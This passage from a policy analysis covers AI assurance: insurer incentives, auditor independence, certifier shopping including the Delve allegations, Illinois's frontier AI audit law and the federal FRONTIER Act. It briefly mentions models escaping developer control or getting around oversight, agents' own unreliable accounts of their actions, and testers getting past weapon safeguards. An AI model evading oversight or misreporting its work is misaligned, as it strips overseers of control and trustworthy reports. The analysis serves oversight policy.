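| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | State licensing boards for accountants | Usually every year |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and behavior of an AI agent | AIUC | Tests every quarter |

The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

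### What an insurer can do with a certificate

An insurer can refuse to cover an uncertified agent, charge more for it, lower the maximum payout or exclude certain kinds of harm. Suppose an uncertified agent has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and a certified one has a 2 percent chance. The expected claims are $40,000 and $20,000 a year, so the insurer could take up to $20,000 off the certified company's annual premium. If the certificate costs $15,000 a year, a company that gets the full discount saves $5,000 a year, even if no customer asks to see the certificate.

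An insurance discount for certified agents only works if those agents cause fewer claims. An insurer that gives the discount for a worthless certificate loses money, so it has good reason to check the certifier's work. But it needs several years of claims to learn whether certification reduces them, and cover for AI is new. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* describes some insurers as only starting to offer it.

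Other kinds of insurance provide some evidence that such terms can change behavior. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and found that they became about 30 percent safer while monitored. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers made multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cover. In both cases the insurer asked for something specific that it could check and that was plausibly linked to claims. A quarterly test of an agent comes closer to this than a certificate for written procedures does, but neither measures behavior as directly as a sensor in a car.

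AIUC's mix of roles could strengthen or weaken its certification. If AIUC pays for the harm its certified agents cause, a lax standard costs it money. If other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC can earn a fee from each certificate and lose little when one turns out to be wrong. Because AIUC also accredits its own auditors, no separate body is in a position to object.

### Building a profession

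In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government set out to make AI assurance a recognized profession. It planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from companies. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A register of qualified people could follow later, which makes sense because a register is of little use until people agree on what its members must know.

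In September 2026 the government followed up with a risk management toolkit for public-sector AI, which Ghanem and Al-Bander examine. Public bodies use it to assess themselves. A team can lower its project's risk score by having people "independent from the AI project team" test the system, but the toolkit does not define how independent they must be, so colleagues from the same public body might qualify.

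Individuals can already buy credentials. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* offers one for lead auditors and is aimed at people with a background in auditing. The professional association ISACA offers another, open to people who hold one of three established auditing or accounting qualifications, according to Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. Both are mainly for auditors who have to learn about AI, which leaves out machine learning specialists who would have to learn auditing. The shortage of people who know both fields suggests that these specialists are needed too. An exam also can't show whether a credential holder did a particular audit carefully, so someone has to inspect the work.

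Large accounting firms see AI assurance as a new source of revenue. Scottish Financial News reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC have been developing AI assurance services. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart describe AI assurance as an opportunity for their members in a joint report, covered in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. PwC UK (2025) launched formal assurance over AI controls alongside its existing advice on AI risk and describes the two services as distinct, but a certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 could not sell both to the same client.

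### Auditors with the same blind spots

The impartiality rules concern people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that these rules are not enough for AI agents, especially when auditors use AI themselves. They grade two other kinds of independence from 0 to 3, in addition to grading who controls the auditor.

One criterion is whether the auditor's technology is independent of the product's. An auditor scores 0 if its AI tools use the same model and software as the product, because such tools tend to miss the same faults. It scores 3 if its tools share no trained component with the product and it gets its data independently.

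The other is independence of evidence. The agent's own account of what it did scores 0, and ordinary logs that the operator could rewrite score 1. Evidence scores 2 if an outside witness holds a record that would expose later changes. It scores 3 if protected hardware also makes it possible to detect records that the provider invented.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, so an audit by a regulator's auditor gets a 0 if it relies on the product's own model. ISO/IEC 42006 and New York City's definition of independence cover only control of the auditor.

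Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with a calculation about an agent that checks a company's invoices. Suppose that when this agent misses a fault, a second agent based on the same model also misses it about nine times in ten. An internal audit team that uses the second agent and reports 60 percent of what it finds reveals about 6 percent of the missed faults (0.1 × 0.6). An outside firm that uses the same model but reports 90 percent of what it finds reveals only 9 percent. An internal team that uses different technology and tamper-evident logs reveals at least 52 percent.

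These numbers come from assumptions, not real audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say only the general pattern holds when they vary those assumptions. The calculation also leaves out faults that human auditors find on their own. A person who reads the invoices by hand does not share the agent's model, so the problem grows as auditors hand more work to AI. Certifiers could still easily adopt part of the proposal by stating in each report which models they used and who could have altered the logs.

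Authentic records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 public addresses it monitored because its tool may have read only part of the data. An auditor could confirm that nobody had tampered with those records and still miss any data the tool hadn't read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

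### Shopping for the easiest certifier

If the hospital's purchasing manager checks only that a certificate exists, one from a lenient certifier is worth as much to the vendor as one from a strict certifier. The strict certifier takes longer, costs more and sometimes refuses certification, so it loses business. It would lose that business even if the vendor had an honest reason for choosing the lenient certifier, such as a deadline.

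Privacy seals for websites show that voluntary certification can attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared the seals with independent ratings of site safety. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Sites with the most to hide gained the most from a seal, and TRUSTe did not do enough to keep them out. In 2014 it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped the yearly review of certified companies more than 1,000 times.

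The most prominent recent allegations concern Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover information security. In March 2026 the anonymous author DeepDelver accused it, in *Delve* (2026), of fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that signed without checking. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), the accusations draw on hundreds of leaked draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 allegedly used the same template, with test results and conclusions filled in before the clients submitted any evidence.

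Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated" and said that no sensitive data had been exposed. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* reports that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on March 28. Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up program that backed it.

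Templates could explain much of the shared wording, since many young companies use the same cloud services and the same controls. They explain less well why a draft would contain a finished conclusion about a company that had not yet sent in its evidence. But the leaked reports were only drafts, and an auditor might have corrected them before signing. Comparing them with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would help settle the question. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but considered them specific enough to take seriously.

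Some of those who spread the story stand to gain from it, including Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services. In its investment analysis *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, Sacra expects the affair to help established rivals such as Vanta, partly because Delve's customers need to redo their certifications.

Customers reportedly paid Delve as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate, far less than traditional auditors charge. Software can make evidence much cheaper to collect, so a low price alone doesn't prove that an audit was poor, but it is a useful warning sign when it falls below the cost of the checks themselves, as it did for the factory audits in Gujarat. Customers have reason to heed such signs because the companies relying on flawed certificates may be the ones that face liability, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose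 Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

SOC 2 work gets less oversight than audits of company accounts. The PCAOB does not inspect it, so accounting firms review one another under an AICPA program, much as the big firms did before Enron. Accreditation adds a layer of checks to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but certifiers in the United States can shop among several accreditation bodies that compete for their business. A certifier without accreditation can still sell certificates to anyone who accepts them.

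A strict certifier also can't warn its competitors about a vendor that fails an audit, because it must generally keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client consents. The vendor can then start afresh with another firm. Accreditation bodies could require certifiers to tell one another about refusals, as the EU AI Act requires of notified bodies, and clients could consent to this in their contracts.

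## Illinois's yearly audits of frontier AI developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. No other US state requires this of frontier developers. The auditor checks whether a developer follows the Act and the safety policy it wrote for itself, so the value of the audit depends heavily on what the developer chose to promise.

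### Which companies need an audit

Under the Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large frontier developer* and must have an audit.

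A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without an audit. It would still have to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's main fines apply only to large developers, so the state could not use them against a start-up that ignored these duties.

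The Act covers only *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model's theft of $200 million from 10,000 pensioners would be too small to count. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

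### What the developer has to write down

The central requirement is a frontier AI framework, the developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing against them;
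- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- having third parties assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
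- making sure that its staff follow these procedures;
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign spy stole a developer's best model, the developer might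 not have to tell Illinois until somebody was hurt.

### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

The audit rules in Section 10(d) of the Act apply from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

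The developer picks the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists as contractors. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of that name for company accounts, but nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from NYU's Stern School of Business, suggests that the state agency in charge, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, should issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

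The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, such as shares. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a $20 million consulting contract between the auditor and the developer would count. The rule for individual auditors is weaker, because the report only has to disclose their conflicts of interest. For example, an engineer who left the developer six months ago could help to audit it.

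The auditor must get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. Unlike the EU's rules for audits of online platforms, the Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run its own tests on a model. If an auditor argues that it needs both, the developer can respond that documents are enough.

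The developer may also impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbidding the auditor to take notes, make copies or keep papers. Some restrictions are necessary because model weights and details of dangerous capabilities are worth stealing. But an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to write an accurate report, and nobody can check the work later if the auditor kept no papers. The Act allows, but does not require, the developer to store the auditor's notes in a locked room on its premises, which would protect the developer's secrets and preserve the evidence.

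The auditor then writes a report that must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework;
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
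- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Incident reports fall under Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer filed them on time, unless the developer commits to timely filing in its framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It can make any redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

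DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act lets officials request access to the report "with redactions". If the attorney general sued a developer, a court could probably order the developer to hand over the full version, but the attorney general would first need enough evidence to sue. This is a serious weakness. Officials could read the full report in confidence, which would still keep trade secrets from competitors, and the Act already exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests.

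A recent voluntary review shows how much redaction can remove. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. An Illinois auditor has no such right under the Act. The developer describes its own redactions, and its confidentiality rules might prevent the auditor from objecting.

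### Safeguards that other regimes have

Section 10(d) is closer to the rules for financial auditors before Enron than to the ones that replaced them. No higher body accredits the auditors or confirms that they are competent, so a developer that hires a weak firm can declare it qualified. The same firm and the same lead auditor may audit a developer indefinitely. There is no cooling-off period, so an auditor can take a job at the developer as soon as the report is finished. The developer can also replace a strict auditor after one year, as X did under the Digital Services Act.

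Nobody inspects the audits either, so if an auditor relies on the developer's own summary of a safety test without reading the results, no inspector will find out. Even if someone else finds out, the Act contains no penalty for careless or dishonest auditors. The lead auditor signs the report, which may discourage carelessness in a small profession where reputations matter, but signatures did not prevent audit failures at Andersen, whose partners also signed their names.

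The lack of compulsory rotation and a cooling-off period is easier to defend than the lack of inspection and penalties for auditors. Rotation works badly if only three or four firms can do the audit, because the old firm would soon be back. A cooling-off period could discourage specialists from becoming auditors. Inspection has neither problem, and with so few developers, two or three state employees with full access could review every report. Penalties would cost the state almost nothing until it had to impose them.

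### Auditing a company against its own promises

The Act does not define "substantially complied" or specify how certain the auditor has to be. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each new model is released, an outside laboratory will test whether it could help someone develop biological weapons. The developer releases ten models in a year, and the laboratory's results for one of them arrive two weeks after its release. An auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance because the developer kept its promise for the other nine, but another could disagree if the model with the late results was the most dangerous.

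The auditor must describe any material deviation whatever the overall verdict, so readers will probably learn more from the list of deviations than from the verdict. Nearly every online platform audited under the Digital Services Act gets a negative verdict, whereas Illinois auditors have enough discretion that nearly every developer might pass.

A second developer's framework might promise to test for biological risks "where appropriate" and say that the developer "may" consult outside laboratories. If the developer then tested two of its ten models and consulted nobody, the auditor would struggle to identify a broken promise, even though the first developer was far more careful. NYU Stern found similar language in real frameworks, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and considers such commitments impossible to audit meaningfully.

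A developer can also change its promises. If the first developer no longer wants to wait for the laboratory, it can delete the promise, publish the new framework with a justification and release the next model untested. Next year's auditor will check its conduct after the change against the weaker framework. The Act requires the developer to publish its justification but sets no standard for whether that justification is good enough.

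A framework must cover all ten subjects, which limits how empty it can be. An auditor could fail a developer that had set no thresholds, for example. The developer must also publish its framework, so rivals, journalists, customers and its own staff can compare it with those of other companies. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the developer that promised outside tests. Legislators could also use the published frameworks to work out which promises are realistic and make those compulsory for all developers.

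The Act also puts some pressure on developers by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk or whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is part of Section 10, so the auditor has to check compliance with it too. If a developer tells the public that its safeguards stop "nearly all" attempts to get help with a weapon, but its internal tests show that a third of them succeed, the auditor should report this even if the framework contains no promise about safeguards. The Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, but this developer could hardly claim that exemption.

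These arguments show that frameworks will have some value, but the main difficulty remains. A vague statement is rarely false, so the ban is hardest on companies that make precise claims. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less, and public pressure to promise more has to outweigh that advice.

NYU Stern defends the audit's limited scope because experts do not yet agree on what makes a model safe enough, but it would like other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. For example, a state could require every developer to test each new frontier model for the listed risks before release, use at least one outside tester and keep the results. An auditor could check all three requirements against records without judging whether the model is safe.

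### What the attorney general can do

Under Section 25, a large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation.

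| Yearly revenue | $1 million fine as a share of revenue | $3 million fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% |

A company with revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could fine that company up to 3 percent of its revenue, or $1.5 billion, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Penalties for several violations in Illinois could add up, but the Illinois Act does not specify how to count violations. If the company broke the same promise with four models and each counted separately, the maximum would be $10 million, or 0.02 percent of its revenue.

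The maximum fine for skipping a first audit might even be lower than the price of the audit. A large developer is still unlikely to skip the audit to save money, because the omission would be obvious. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement. The agency must publish a list of those that have filed, and anyone can check their websites for an audit report. The harm to a developer's reputation would probably cost it more than the fine. The fine matters more for subtler violations that outsiders cannot see, but it is also least effective against them.

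An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. Unlike a platform under the Digital Services Act, the developer does not have to either carry out the recommendations or explain why it refuses. Illinois officials cannot use the state's law to stop the release of a model, even if the report is alarming. They would have to prove a violation in court and collect a fine while the model stayed on sale.

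Employees may make enforcement easier. The law bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger to the public, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who knows what the developer removed from the audit report could tell investigators.

### Powerful models below the threshold

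Legislators used training compute to define the frontier because more compute had generally produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for this measure but recommended that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with others as the technology changed. The Illinois threshold is fixed in the statute, so only legislators can change it. The agency can recommend a change in its yearly reports, the first due by January 2029.

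The threshold may already be out of date. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 operations. A discussion on the forum LessWrong refers to a later clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Illinois's broad way of counting operations therefore does not bring these models over the threshold.

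The Act may still cover Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. In December 2025, Anthropic also published its framework under California's law, which has the same threshold, and described itself as a frontier developer (Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025)).

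A covered company can sell models that the Act does not cover. The developer's framework and the reports that accompany new releases need to cover only its *frontier models*. Suppose a developer trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and, a year later, a better one with 5 × 10^25. The developer needs a yearly audit, but the auditor has no duty to examine how the developer tested the better model. The Act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. An audit could omit some of a developer's best-selling and most capable models, and readers of the report might not realize this.

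A second company that trained only the smaller model would have no duties under the Act, even if its revenue were $10 billion. It would not have to tell the state how it had counted its operations, much as a New York employer can quietly decide that the hiring law does not cover its software. However, there are far fewer AI developers to watch than employers.

The most obvious remedy is a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover the well-funded start-up that Illinois misses. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

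David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which uses the same compute threshold. He warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about the compute threshold alone, because computing gets cheaper and more companies will cross it every year. The financial tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exclude most of them, since few start-ups earn $500 million or spend $1 billion a year on research.

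Pretraining loss is no better as a single measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it to set common limits, but pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital cites three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Tests of the finished model come closer to what matters, but a developer does not know the results until it has trained the model and might be tempted to test less thoroughly.

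Illinois could fix much of the problem without a perfect measure. It could keep a numerical test for which companies the Act covers, and make each company's framework apply to every model that performs about as well as its best one. Developers already run the tests needed to compare their own models. The Act would still miss companies that never cross the 10^26 compute threshold, so the state would also need a lower threshold or a spending test for them.

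### California's and New York's laws

The Illinois Act is modeled on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the logic of the California law. Companies know most about their own technology, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence. Officials can then check the companies' claims and learn what later laws should require. Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step but want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI, since disclosure is of limited use if nobody can verify it.

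New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed it with an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but NYU Stern reports that the requirement was "quietly stripped" during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York's amended law nor California's requires an independent audit.

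| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Compute and revenue thresholds | 10^26 operations, $500 million | The same | The same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
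| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The California, New York and Illinois laws reinforce one another. Most large developers will already have published a framework for California before Illinois requires one, so the extra cost in Illinois is mainly the audit and a share of the agency's expenses. Anyone can read the audit reports online, so officials in California and New York can use them too. If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer broke a framework it also uses in California, California's attorney general learns of a possible violation without paying for an audit.

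A developer can also comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law that the agency has designated as equivalent. Illinois added the condition that this law require audits at least as strict as Illinois's, so a law that only required disclosure would not replace the audit. Congress could still override the Illinois Act altogether.

### Who wanted the audits, and who will do them

The bill met little opposition in the legislature, passing the Senate 52 to 5 in May (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*) and the House unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

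Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill. OpenAI favors several states adopting nearly identical laws until they amount to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Self-interest can largely explain the companies' support, though it may still be sincere. They already publish frameworks, the fines are small for them, and one template is cheaper to follow than 50 different laws. Anthropic's own proposals go further than the Act by having an independent evaluator judge how large the catastrophic risks are, but are weaker in having the developer itself certify each year that it had followed its framework.

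Anthropic also proposed several of the safeguards that Illinois left out. It wants governments to explore licensing evaluators and to consider cooling-off periods and a common fund to pay for evaluations. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. These safeguards would bring the Illinois system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

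The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing in its proposals that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist". NYU Stern replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will encourage people to become auditors.

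The severity of the shortage depends on what the auditors have to do. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for three months, the audits would occupy about 25 people full time for a year. Even a field of a few hundred specialists could supply that many, especially since accountants and security auditors can do much of the work of comparing developers' promises with their records. Judging whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon takes much rarer skills, but Section 10(d) mostly does not require auditors to make that judgment. The trade groups' objection would be stronger against the kind of evaluation Anthropic proposes.

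The lack of agreed methods is a better reason for concern, because no official body could settle a disagreement between two auditors. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before 2028 so they can find and fix problems early. If developers and auditors published what they learned from these trials, they could also begin to agree on common methods.

Other states are starting to address the quality of auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws that California passed in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. California's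 register does not have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The first developers to be audited in Illinois will therefore have to choose their auditors a year before any state has a complete list of them.

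## The FRONTIER Act: licensing the auditors

A frontier developer in Illinois can hire any auditor it considers competent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress numbered H.R. 9925, would let the largest developers choose only among federally licensed assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois's auditors mostly don't have to do.

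Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that they drew it from their much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no further action in September. Late that month, it was unclear whether senators would even introduce their own bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). If both chambers have not passed the FRONTIER Act by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

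### Two checks for two sizes of developer

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the state laws do. It sorts the developers of these models into tiers, each with one threshold for revenue and another for spending on AI development over the past three years. A developer must exceed both to fall into a tier.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
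| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Required check | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and IVO assessment |
| Question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

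(The last three rows of the right-hand column describe the IVO assessment.) The upper tier probably includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others.

Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside laboratory to test whether every new model will help with biological weapons. The laboratory gets past one model's safeguards in one attempt out of five and reports this. The developer releases the model anyway, because its framework requires only the test. A compliance auditor would find that the developer had followed its framework, but an IVO should report that the safeguards are too weak.

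The compliance audit follows the Illinois audit closely, even in its wording, but it is stronger. The auditor may question staff and examine systems as well as read documents. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that skipped its audit for a year could owe up to $365 million. The federal government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. These would make it harder for a developer to pass its audit by promising very little, though how much harder depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

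The bill is less clear about which version of the audit report the government sees. One clause gives federal officials a redacted copy on request, while another requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would do well to keep only the clause requiring unredacted copies.

The spending test brings in some well-funded start-ups that Illinois misses. A company that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would need an audit, but one that earned $40 million would not, however much it spent. The government could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but not lower them. The bill tells officials to consider advances in efficiency when they set the thresholds, but such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power.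 This is already a practical problem. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

### Can anyone measure an acceptable risk?

An IVO has to determine whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if

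expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe

Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year, and the feared catastrophe is an engineered disease that kills a million people. If each life counts for $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion, and the model passes as long as the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below 0.2 percent. The expected harm is $5 billion a year at a probability of 0.05 percent and $100 billion at 1 percent.

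Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart. There is no record of such disasters from which to calculate a rate, and laboratory tests measure what a model can do, not how many people will try to misuse it or how many will succeed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most.

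The benefits are hard to estimate too. An expert on pathogens would have to forecast how much the model will help medical researchers and programmers. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count the model's total benefit or only what it adds to that of earlier models. If last year's model already provides $19 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds only $1 billion to weigh against any extra danger.

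Even with perfect estimates, the test would allow some bad decisions. A model with benefits of $20 billion and an expected harm of $15 billion passes, even if a $10 million filter would halve the risk. British workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Adding a similar duty would improve the bill. An assessor could also check it more easily than the current test, because comparing a filter's cost with its effect takes far less guesswork than estimating all of a model's benefits and harms.

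An IVO would have to replace the test with something measurable. For example, it might require that expert testers get useful help with a weapon in no more than one of every 1,000 attempts. Anyone with the right skills can check that, but choosing 1,000 rather than 100 is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Under the bill, the IVO proposes such criteria when it applies for a license, and a government official approves them. This is better than letting each developer decide, even though the criteria will only loosely match the legal definition.

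### Getting a license

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license the auditors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the licensing rules. When deciding on licenses, the Under Secretary could consult panels of experts in particular risks.

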